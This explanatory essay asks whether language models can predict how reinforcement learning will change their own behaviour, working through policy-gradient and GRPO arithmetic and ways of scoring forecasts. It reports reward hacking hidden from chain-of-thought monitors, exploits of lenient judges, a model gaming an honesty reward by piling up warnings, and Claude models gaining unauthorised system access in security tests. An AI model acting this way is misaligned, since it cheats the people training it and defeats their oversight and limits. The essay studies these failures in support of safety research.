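# Can language models predict how reinforcement learning will change their own behaviour?

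## The question and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making the better-scored behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use RL late in training to teach skills such as programming and to shape how a model treats its users. RL sometimes changes a model's behaviour in ways that its developers did not intend and discovered only afterwards. A language model can read a description of a planned training run, so developers could ask it how the run will change its behaviour. It is an open empirical question whether the model's answer would be accurate, and whether it would be more accurate than a forecast from another source.

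### The Gemini 4 Argon case

In October 2026 Google published a safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Like most recent models, Argon can write out its reasoning before it answers, and developers search that text for signs of misconduct. One passage of the report describes a training run in which the scoring covered a model's written reasoning, and what then happened to the model's reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task.

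The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model, including Argon. During the run, hacking-related words became less frequent in the model's reasoning (a relative fall of 61%), and features associated with reward hacking became more frequent in its solutions (a relative rise of 26%). The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer available to the scoring, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google took as evidence that pressure on the reasoning had caused the decline.

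The 61% is based on word counts and the 36.4% is a share of hacks, so they measure different things. Nearly two thirds of the hacks were still in the open at the end. But a developer who watched only the vocabulary would have thought hacking was declining when the solutions suggested it was increasing. This was one small run with one comparison run, so it shows that such an effect can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

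Google found the effect by going back to an existing run. The developers could instead have asked the model for a prediction before the first update. They could have described the tasks and the reward, explained that the scoring would cover its reasoning, and asked what would happen to its shortcuts. A good answer would have predicted that how often the model takes shortcuts and how often it mentions them would move in opposite directions.

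General knowledge is enough for part of that answer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that training against the written reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) makes it much less useful for monitoring, and that selecting against observed reward hacking may only hide the tendency to hack. A model that had seen this argument in its training text could have predicted the direction of the change without knowing anything specific about itself. The size of the change is harder to predict, because the argument gives a forecaster no basis for expecting the silent share to rise from about one hack in nine to more than one in three.

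### What training changes

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers stored in the program, often many billions of them. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. New instructions from a user change only the input text, and their effect normally ends with the conversation. Training changes the weights, so it can affect any later conversation, even on subjects the training didn't cover.

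A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further in two main ways.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer they like, and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. All the answers are written or chosen before training begins.

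RL needs no example answers. It needs tasks and a way of scoring attempts at them, and developers usually call the two together, with any software the model may operate, an environment. One round of RL has three steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task. Each sampled attempt is a rollout. It may be a single short answer, or hours of work with many commands and their results.
2. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, the reward. The scorer may be a set of software tests, a comparison with a known solution, or another language model with a marking guide.
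3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the better-scored rollouts become more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely.

Then the next round starts, with rollouts from the adjusted model.

In a made-up programming task with eight rollouts, a program earns 1 point if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Five programs fail. Two pass because they solve the problem. One passes because it lists the outputs the tests check for, and it would be useless on any other input. All three passing programs get the same reward, so the update favours the list as well as the two real solutions. If the list is easier to produce than a solution, it may make up a growing share of the passing rollouts over the following rounds. The exact effect on each rollout depends on the mathematics of the update, but that effect is based on the score, so the developers' intentions matter only as far as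 the score captures them.

The effect of a run therefore depends on more than the skill it is meant to teach. A training recipe is the full specification of a run: the starting model, the tasks and their order, the reward, and settings such as the number of rollouts per task and the size of each adjustment. Changing any of these can change the outcome. In Google's case, even with the same tasks, the result would have depended on whether the scoring covered the reasoning or only the solutions.

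For a forecaster, the largest practical difference between SFT and RL is what they can read before the run. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts which kinds of bad behaviour SFT will bring out in a model. Its main component is an AI auditor that searches the 1,000 training examples before the run, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or the kind of bad behaviour. An RL run has no such dataset, because later versions of the model will write most of the text that shapes it. A forecaster can read the tasks and the scoring code, and can sample some rollouts from the starting model, but has to predict how the rollouts will change as the weights change.

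It is also hard to predict how far an effect of training will spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) compares two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write code full of security holes. The model then recommended theft and violence to people who wanted to make money, and suggested expired medications to a bored user. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of flawed data. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst RL environments they could find. That model cheated and hacked on graded tasks, but where there was no grade it behaved no worse than the regular version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It misbehaved only when the prompt announced a grade and the setting made a grader plainly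 visible. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to SFT versus RL. Still, a forecaster who expected broad misconduct because of the first experiment would have been wrong about the second.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Research on whether language models "know themselves" covers several different tasks, and success at one of them is weak evidence of success at another.

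| Task | Example question to the model | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting present behaviour | If a user insists that your correct answer is wrong, how often do you give in? | Tests of the model as it stands |
| Describing a behaviour after training | (After training on insecure code) How safe is the code that you write? | Tests of the trained model |
| Predicting behaviour after training still to come | You now leave 11% of your reward hacks unmentioned. What will the share be after this run? | The same test before and after the run |
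| Predicting a run's score curve | What average reward will this run reach after 500 rounds? | The log of rewards from the run |

When a model predicts its present behaviour, its weights don't change, so developers can ask for a prediction and test it on the same model in the same afternoon. Even this seems difficult. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine behavioural evaluations, and found that asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave equally good predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models trained to predict how an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour did so substantially better than the untrained versions. This is still prediction of present behaviour, because the edit changes the input and not the weights.

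A model's ability to describe a behaviour after training does not show that it could have predicted that behaviour beforehand. If training leads a model to write insecure code, and the model then describes its code as insecure, it may have some access to its new tendencies, or the description may be another effect of the same training. Before training, the model had none of these changes in its weights and would have had to infer them from the training recipe.

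The prediction that matters for the Google case is about future training. A training-effect forecast is a probability or a number, stated before a training run, for how that run will change some measured behaviour. It is a self-forecast if it comes from the model about to be trained. Any other source, whether a person, a different model or a statistical formula, is an external forecaster. One possible advantage of self-forecasts is privileged access, which means the model knows something about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural data does not. A self-forecast can also be useful without privileged access if the model reasons well about training in general, but a stronger model could probably do that better.

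Score curves are the easiest of the four to mistake for what overseers need, because they also concern the future of an RL run. They record how much reward the model earns, but a model can earn reward either by doing the task or by exploiting the scoring. Anthropic saw exploitation in February 2026, during the RL training of Claude Mythos Preview. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that the run included a reward meant to encourage honesty, and that the model learned to pile up warnings and qualifications because they improved its score. It also wrote comments to a supposed reviewer in tasks that had none. A forecaster could have predicted the run's score accurately without predicting either habit.

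### Why overseers want forecasts, and what evidence there is

Developers now mostly learn about such habits after the model has them. Anthropic went back to a version of Mythos Preview from three days earlier and changed the environments before continuing training. Xataka reports that in April the company froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month, and its review found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had missed some of these faults, dismissing real warnings as false alarms. Other problems were discovered even later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. According to Fortune (2026), both Anthropic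 and OpenAI have pointed to their RL environments as one source of the problems.

A reliable forecast would let developers fix a training recipe while it is still easy to change, before it produces a badly behaved model. Chen and colleagues add that developers who find a fault after training often respond with more training, and that doing this repeatedly may lead the model to fit the tests that exposed the fault, or to hide it. They also expect forecasts to matter more as AI systems run their own training experiments with no person there to notice a bad result. How accurate a forecast must be to justify starting, changing or stopping a run depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed fault would do.

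As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a language model's predictions of how an RL run would change its own behaviour against the actual run. In the nearest test, Chen and colleagues asked models to forecast the effects of SFT on themselves. The models did slightly worse than chance at distinguishing cases where bad behaviour emerged from cases where it did not. This result is discouraging but ambiguous, because the models were weaker than the outside models used as forecasters and may have been poor at forecasting of any sort. Chen and colleagues list RL as a setting still to be tested.

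Any answer for RL has to be inferred from related work, and each kind of work leaves a different gap. Studies of present behaviour test whether a model has accurate information about its behaviour before training, which it would presumably need to forecast changes, but they involve no training. Studies in which models forecast how SFT will change them do involve training, but the forecaster can read the training data in advance. In other experiments, language models forecast the RL runs of other models. The forecaster has no special connection to the model being trained, so these experiments cannot reveal privileged access. Simulators of RL, which imitate the effect of a run without carrying it out in full, may predict a good deal about what the run will do, but they don't require the model to make a forecast.

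## Working out what an RL update will reinforce

Before an RL run starts, developers choose the rule that will turn rollouts into weight changes, so a forecaster can calculate part of the run's effect without seeing any rollouts. For a single choice between behaviours, the forecaster can use the rule to work out the expected direction and size of the first change, and which facts about the model and the reward affect it. These calculations become less reliable over a long run and on prompts outside the training tasks.

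### The update for a single choice

Suppose that a model does one of several things when it gets a task: it solves the task honestly, exploits a flaw in the scoring, or gives up. Let p(b) be the probability of behaviour b, and r(b) the average reward that b earns. In the simplest mathematical model of this choice, every behaviour has a number z(b), its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

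p(b) = exp(z(b)) / Σ exp(z(c)), where the sum runs over all behaviours c.

Raising a behaviour's logit raises its probability, through the same function that language models use to compute token probabilities. The average reward over all behaviours is R = Σ p(c) × r(c), where p(c) is the probability of behaviour c and r(c) is its reward. Training is meant to raise R.

If z(b) rises by a tiny amount ε, p(b) rises by ε × p(b) × (1 − p(b)). The probability of every other behaviour c falls by ε × p(b) × p(c), which keeps the total at 1. Multiplying each of these changes by the reward of its behaviour and adding them up gives the effect on the average reward:

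change in R = ε × p(b) × (r(b) − R).

RL researchers call the model under training a policy, and policy-gradient methods move each logit in proportion to its effect on R. With η for the step size, one update is

Δz(b) = η × p(b) × (r(b) − R).

*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) uses the same expression for the expected gradient. The change depends on how often the model already shows the behaviour, p(b), and on how far the behaviour's reward is above or below the average, r(b) − R. A behaviour with a reward of 0.5 becomes more common if the average is 0.3 and less common if the average is 0.6. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) relates this to the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which types fitter than average spread at the expense of the rest.

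A real training program compares the reward of each sampled rollout with an average, without having the values of p(b) or R. The difference, called the rollout's advantage, determines how strongly the update pushes that rollout's probability up or down. p(b) still affects the update because it determines how often the behaviour is sampled. A behaviour with a 2% share appears in about 2% of the rollouts, and only those rollouts can push it up directly.

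### A worked example

Suppose that in the made-up programming task from the previous section, honest attempts pass the tests 30% of the time, while the exploit of listing the expected outputs always passes. With 1 point for a pass, the average reward gap between the exploit and honest work is 0.7. The model initially uses the exploit in 2% of its rollouts.

With p for the exploit's share, the average reward is R = p + 0.3(1 − p). The exploit earns 0.7(1 − p) more than this average and honest work earns 0.7p less. One update therefore raises the exploit's logit by 0.7p(1 − p)η and lowers the honest logit by the same amount. The difference between the two logits equals the log-odds of the exploit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which changes by

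2p(1 − p) × 0.7 × η.

At p = 2% this is 0.027η. At p = 50% it is 0.35η, almost thirteen times as much. With η = 1, chosen only for illustration, the exploit rate takes about 19 updates to rise from 2% to 4%, about 13 more to reach 10%, and then only 19 more to reach 90%. A developer who read a hundred rollouts after the first 19 updates would expect to find four exploits, compared with two at the start, and could easily miss the trend.

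*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes how softmax policy gradient can be exponentially slow to leave a state in which one inferior action has nearly all the probability. So if a behaviour's frequency hasn't risen early in a run, that is poor evidence that the behaviour will stay rare.

### Groups of rollouts

The equation gives the average change over all the rollouts the model might produce, but an update uses only the ones it did produce. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, the training program samples a group of rollouts on the same task and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. If each rollout has a 2% chance of using the exploit, a group of 16 has a 72% chance (0.98^16) of containing no exploit, and a group of 64 has a 27% chance (0.98^64).

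A group without the exploit can still make it less likely. If some honest attempts pass, the update makes them more likely, so the total probability of other behaviours must fall. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simplified softmax model: when a group earns positive reward, the update lowers the logits of behaviours that the group didn't contain, even those that would have earned full reward. The paper also gives a formula for the chance that a group produces an update while missing a rare rewarded behaviour. For the exploit in the worked example, that chance is 69% for groups of 4, 80% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 16 and 27% for groups of 64. It is lower for very small groups because they often produce no update, and for large ones because they usually contain the exploit. The exploit still gains on average, but only from a minority of the groups,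 and a short run may have few of those.

GRPO normally also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. If three of eight rollouts pass, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. A passing rollout then has an advantage of 1.29 instead of 0.625, and a failing one −0.77 instead of −0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems.

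Dividing by the standard deviation matters most on hard tasks. In the worked example, it turns the initial reward gap of 0.7 into about 1.5 standard deviations. If honest attempts passed only 2% of the time, the raw gap would be 0.98, or 1.4 times as large, but the gap in standard deviations would be about 5.0, or 3.3 times as large. An exploit with the same starting share is therefore reinforced much more strongly on tasks that the model rarely solves honestly.

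### Counting the groups that succeed

If RL reinforces a rare behaviour only through groups in which it appears and earns reward, the number of such groups might predict whether the model ever learns it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this with a useful behaviour instead of an exploit. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model has to open a locked chest using a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in a few puzzles it never works and the hammer does. If those make up 5% of puzzles, the hammer becomes the better choice after two failures with the key. The researchers varied how often the training puzzles included a switch to the hammer at that point, from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000, to control how rare the behaviour was before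 RL.

A standard run had 200 updates with 512 attempts each. Before a run, the researchers estimated the chance q that a single attempt on a given problem would switch in time and win. A group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding these probabilities over all groups in the planned run gives the expected number of groups with at least one success.

The expected number of successful groups predicted which of 400 runs learned to switch. A run had an even chance of learning with about 35 expected successful groups, roughly a one in ten chance with 10, and a nine in ten chance with 80. Few runs learned the switch partially. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none of the nine rules tested, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. Where the switch was too rare, RL reduced its small initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

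Counting attempts instead would have given worse predictions. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when the groups had 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. A second success in the same group adds little. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, the number of runs that learned to switch rose from 1 to 10 of 10, because each showing creates a new group. They also gave 20 runs four or eight times the budget at a level of rarity where no run had previously succeeded. The count predicted that 15.1 of these runs would succeed, and 15 did.

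In the worked example, 28% of groups of 16 contain the exploit, so 35 successful groups would take about 127 groups, or 2,000 rollouts. Groups of 64 would need only 48 groups but 3,100 rollouts. These totals only illustrate the calculation, because the threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated part of the study with twelve changes to the recipe, for a total of 910 runs including those with the original recipe. Successful groups remained the best thing to count, but a lower learning rate (a smaller step size) raised the threshold two- or threefold, and dividing by the standard deviation raised it by about half. A curve fitted to all the settings worked for a new setting only if it lay between ones already tried. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters. Settings matter beyond these puzzles too, as *SimHack*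 (2026) finds that a model's initial rate of reward hacking does not by itself determine when hacking takes off.

### The same arithmetic in larger models

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, applied similar reasoning to reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems, with other language models judging its answers. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never produced such answers by itself (only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the study's 14 patterns), so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce each pattern at a low, controlled rate. Before RL, they measured how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure.

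The model exploited a judge in 12 of 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting that pattern from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been right in 6 of these runs, and predicting it from the model's own rate alone would have been right in 2. All 12 runs used hard problems, on which an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones. These results are good evidence that a forecaster needs to know about both the model and the scorer, but weaker evidence about exploits that arise naturally, because three control runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

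Reflection AI used the log-odds equation from the worked example in training a far larger model, an open-weight one with 501 billion parameters (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The company found that behaviours present before RL could become much more or much less common during it. To predict the change, it scored a few dozen groups of rollouts at the start of a run and measured each behaviour's share and its reward gap in standard deviations. It then applied the equation with a single learning-speed constant fitted to one finished run.

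Across 318 runs, a version of the equation for reward predicted the gains on each part of the reward with a correlation of 0.79. The comparison method, which looked only at the best reward the starting model could reach in several tries, had a correlation of 0.46. Both methods predicted reward rather than behaviour. Reflection AI also reports that the behaviour equation correctly predicted whether particular misbehaviours would increase or decrease under different rewards. The company says it used such predictions to reduce unnecessary formatting and over-reliance on templates.

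Self-forecasts should be compared with methods like this one, which use sampled rollouts and don't require the model to know anything about itself. These methods need someone to specify which behaviour to look for, and the behaviour has to be common enough to appear in the sample. A model that knew its own rare tendencies could add most when one of those conditions isn't met.

Training can reinforce a trait that the scorer does not directly reward, because rollouts with that trait tend to score well for some other reason. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with fitness. Here, reward takes the place of fitness. Over 20 GRPO updates with a reward for correct answers only, internal features of the model that correlated positively with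 reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of the change happened within about five updates. The correlation can change during training, so measuring it once at the start predicts the direction of the change better than its final size.

### Spillover to other prompts

The softmax model above gives every behaviour its own logit. In a language model, the same weights produce every answer, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

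For any prompt and answer, a developer can in principle calculate a gradient. This is a list with one number for each weight, and each number gives the rate at which the answer's log-probability rises as that weight increases. Suppose that an update reinforces answer y to prompt x. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive its effect on another answer y′ to another prompt x′, for small steps:

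change in the log-probability of y′ = η × K × A.

Here A is the advantage of y, and K measures how far the two gradients overlap, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Rewarding y makes y′ more likely if K is positive and less likely if K is negative. If K is zero, the probability of y′ doesn't change.

Calculating K for a large model takes an enormous amount of compute, so Nguyen and colleagues tracked the changes in probability instead. In their maths runs, updates increasingly affected problems outside the current batch, and correct solutions from the starting model became less likely. One model could solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and RL shifted the model towards it. The model made the same shift on a separate test set, even though code had worked better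 there.

Spillover has also occurred in commercial products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful style, which the company applied only when the prompt asked for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers with the creature words. As mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A forecaster who knew where the reward applied might well have predicted a rise only under the Nerdy prompt. But behaviour can also stay within the setting where it was rewarded. The Claude version that Qi and colleagues trained on bad environments cheated only on graded tasks. A forecaster has no obvious way to tell from a description of the training recipe which outcome to expect.

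Spillover can even make a behaviour more likely in situations where the model never tried it. In one puzzle run, the model never used the alternative tool for one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching to that tool for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues think it had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. Such spillover makes any forecast that treats each task separately less reliable.

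### Why effects compound

In the worked example, the exploit's growth depends on its current share, p. A higher share puts more exploits into the next round's groups, which makes the update larger until the share passes 50%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar feedback loop for GRPO and two related methods, in which the growing probability of a strategy with an edge suppresses the others, so the model tends towards a single strategy.

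The average reward also changes during training. When the exploit has a 2% share, the average is 0.31, so a different trick that passes half the time would become more common. When the exploit has a 90% share, the average is 0.93, and the same trick would become less common. In four of their additional runs, Lyu and colleagues gave the model two patterns, one that it produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The pattern produced more often took hold first in all four runs, as exposure predicted, but by the end the pattern accepted more often had replaced it in three. In those three, measurements made before training had identified the first exploit but not the one the model ended up using.

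An RL effect can compound from one model to the next. OpenAI found many creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and points to a loop in which rollouts from a rewarded model become examples for later training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and testers immediately noticed that it used these words often. A forecast limited to one RL run would leave out the effect on later models.

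### What a self-forecaster would need

A model that forecasts the effects of its own RL run needs several kinds of information, and only some of it could come from the model itself:

- Its present sampling rates on the training tasks (the model could know these from inside). The rates follow from its weights, but that doesn't mean that the model can report them, and the work of Blandfort and Pawar gives some reason for doubt.
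- The reward and its flaws (developers must supply these). General knowledge can suggest common loopholes, but scorers differ. One judge in the study by Lyu and colleagues accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, and the model from which that judge had been fine-tuned did so on 13%. Developers may not know about a flaw themselves, in which case the best they can provide is the scoring code or a sample of scored answers.
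- The settings, such as group size, learning rate and number of updates (developers must supply these). The model would also need results from an earlier run with a similar recipe, because the settings alone don't reveal how fast a behaviour will grow.
- The spillover to other prompts (nobody knows this beforehand). Developers could estimate gradient overlaps for the first update at great cost, but the overlaps change with the weights. The model has no direct view of them, since answering a question doesn't involve computing gradients.
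- The rollouts that the run will happen to sample (nobody knows these beforehand). Near the threshold in the puzzle experiments, two runs with the same configuration could end in opposite ways, so even a forecaster with all the other information could give only a probability.

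## Posing a forecast that can be scored

Two RL runs with the same recipe can produce different behaviour, so a single run can't refute a forecast that gives a 70% chance of more reward hacking. Researchers have to collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened. Each forecast also has to be precise enough to check against measurements taken after training, so researchers have to make several choices before they ask a model for a forecast.

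A recent RL study contains nearly everything needed to pose a good forecasting question, although it involved no forecasts. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) deliberately rewarded misconduct in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and measured many behaviours before and after training. Their maths recipe rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. Their coding recipe used programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating. They also ran RL on "character-trained" versions of the model, which had first learned a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation.

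### Choices to make before training

The question starts from a fixed training recipe. The maths recipe had 60 GRPO updates, each with 64 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. Half of the prompts were harmful requests, and the rest were borderline requests and ordinary chat. Every request appeared twice, once in plain form and once as a maths problem. Another language model gave each answer a reward between 0 and 1 for how fully it delivered what the user wanted. For harmful requests in plain form, the reward had a minus sign, so the model gained by refusing those and answering the maths versions. A forecaster who didn't know about the minus sign might well predict that the model would stop refusing altogether.

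The question must also specify the training update at which the behaviour will be measured. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues used a different trigger, an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. Without this paragraph, the model answered up to a third of harmful requests midway through training, but fewer than 1% by the end.

The next step is to define the behaviour and how to measure it, since "harmfulness" alone is too vague to score. Khursheed and colleagues took 313 harmful requests that did not appear in training, sampled three answers to each, and had a language model rate the harm from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of requests with an average rating of at least 3. The result can depend on the details of the definition. When they tested for emergent misalignment with eight open questions, one character-trained version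 gave no egregiously misaligned answers, but 40.5% of its answers counted as subtly misaligned. Most of those were tagged as politically sensitive views, and the constitution had taught this version to favour America.

Any training moves measured rates a little, so the question needs a threshold for a change that counts. Statistical significance is too weak a test by itself. With 200 test questions, Chen and colleagues note, a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. They therefore also fine-tuned each model on six harmless datasets, measured how far its misbehaviour rates drifted, and required any rise to exceed

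floor = μ + K × σ.

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drift, and K is a multiplier chosen so that drift from harmless training rarely exceeds the floor. If the six drifts were 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 points and K were 2, the floor would be 3.6 points.

Harmless RL runs can play the same role. When Khursheed and colleagues replaced the harmful maths problems with benign prompts, the harmfulness rate of two character-trained versions on maths problems still rose, from at most 1.4% to roughly 8%. A threshold of 10 percentage points would lie above that drift. Without such a control, a forecast that rewarded cheating would lead to more lying could be credited for a rise that also occurs after ordinary RL. On a test of honesty under pressure, one version's lying rate rose from 18.2% to 20.0% after the coding recipe, which rewarded cheating, but it reached 22.7% after RL on ordinary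 bug-fixing tasks.

Some researchers leave out borderline cases. *Would this change your answer?* counts an edit to a prompt as changing a behaviour if it moves the behaviour's rate by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if it moves the rate by at most 15. Excluding the edits in between makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the questions easier than the ones developers will face.

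Repeating a run with different random seeds shows how much the outcome depends on chance. The constitution included a preference for six cheeses, and after the coding recipe one run of a character-trained version still chose them on 359 of 360 questions, while another run of the same version chose them on only 46.4%. Their average, 73%, is far from both results. Khursheed and colleagues excluded a third run that broke down, with the written reasoning missing on most turns. Researchers should state before a forecasting test which faults make a run void, because otherwise they could be tempted to drop the runs that contradict a forecast.

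The researchers should then record the forecast, the exact prompt and the scoring rule before the first update. Blandfort and Pawar took a similar precaution in their work on present behaviour. They chose their prompts on one part of the data, wrote down their claims, and scored the reserved part once. They also reported the three results that differed from what they had written. A published study is a weaker test than a new run, because a model may have read the results. *It's Just a Small Weapon* would therefore be a fair test only for models whose training text ends before it was published.

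The last choice is which baseline to compare the forecast with. The simplest is a forecast of no change. Another is the share of earlier runs in which the behaviour rose, and a third is the average result of the same training recipe on other models. All three are easy to compute once the data exist, and none requires asking the model.

### One question and its answers

With these choices made, a question about the maths recipe could read: "After 60 updates, what share of the 313 maths-form requests will gpt-oss-20b answer harmfully, and how likely is a rise of more than 10 points?" The forecaster would receive:

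- the full recipe, including the judge's instructions and the minus sign
- a sample of training requests in both forms, with the starting model's answers and their rewards
- the rates before training (8% for maths-form requests and 0% for plain ones)
- the definition of the harmfulness rate, with a few example items, and the rule for what counts as a rise.

Chen and colleagues gave their forecasters similar information for SFT, with 100 training examples in place of the tasks and rewards. They explained the floor in words but withheld its value, because a developer would need six training runs to calculate it.

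The same package can support questions about other behaviours. If the test included only behaviours that rose, a forecaster could get a perfect score by always predicting a rise. Khursheed and colleagues measured enough behaviours to avoid this problem:

| Behaviour of gpt-oss-20b | Recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to maths-form requests | Maths | Rose from 8% to 82% |
| Harmful answers to requests in the form of programming tasks | Maths | Rose somewhat |
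| Harmful answers to plain requests, story scenes, or requests that begin with "Hypothetically" | Maths | Barely changed |
| Cheating on short coding problems with contradictory tests | Coding | Rose from 3% to 38% |
| Cheating on larger software tasks, and on writing tasks with a stated scoring rule | Coding | Rose slightly |
| Egregious emergent misalignment | Both | Stayed at or below 0.5% |

The two large rises follow fairly directly from the rewards. Predicting how little the misconduct would spread is harder. Each test had 200 answers, so the 0.5% for emergent misalignment is a single answer.

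The character-trained versions would be a harder test for a self-forecaster. Before the maths recipe, they answered at most 1.4% of the maths-form requests harmfully, and most of them had learned a rule against causing harm. A model that reasoned from its rules would have predicted a low rate. The actual rate averaged 60% after 60 updates, and after 120 it was close to the original model's 92%. The rule doesn't explain the slower rise, because a version trained without it reached 59% after 60 updates, within the range of the versions that had it.

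### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose researchers have 100 forecasts and the behaviour rises in 22 cases, about the same share as in Chen and colleagues' test set. Always answering "no" would be right 78% of the time, but it would miss all 22 increases, which are the cases that matter.

The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the rise happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the rise happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 22% earns

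0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22² = 0.172.

Always answering "no" (a probability of zero) scores 0.220, and always answering 50% scores 0.250. Always answering 22% scores 0.172, so a forecaster has to score below that to show that it can tell the cases apart. The 22% should come from earlier runs, since nobody knows the share in the test set beforehand. If earlier runs had suggested 35%, always answering 35% would have scored 0.189.

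AUROC measures only how well the forecasts rank the cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a rise received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one, counting ties as half. If two cases with a rise had forecasts of 70% and 30%, and three without had 40%, 20% and 10%, the ranking is right in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Dividing all five forecasts by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but worsens the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.362. Any constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5.

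Balanced accuracy is the average of the forecaster's accuracy on cases with a rise and its accuracy on cases without one. It requires a cutoff that turns probabilities into "yes" or "no", and researchers should choose the cutoff on separate data, as Chen and colleagues did.

Skill measures a forecaster's error relative to a baseline's. For Brier scores it is 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score), so 1 is perfect, 0 is equal to the baseline, and a negative value is worse than the baseline. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) subtracts the baseline's score instead of dividing by it. In its example, a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases could score 0.95 by always predicting no change.

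The last two forecasters in the table below flag the same 24 of the 100 cases, catching 11 of the 22 rises and raising 13 false alarms.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Skill against "nothing changes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for every case | 78% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.220 | 0 |
| 22% for every case | 78% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.172 | 0.22 |
| 100% for flagged cases, 0% for others | 76% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.240 | −0.09 |
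| 46% for flagged cases, 14% for others (cutoff 30%) | 76% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.154 | 0.30 |

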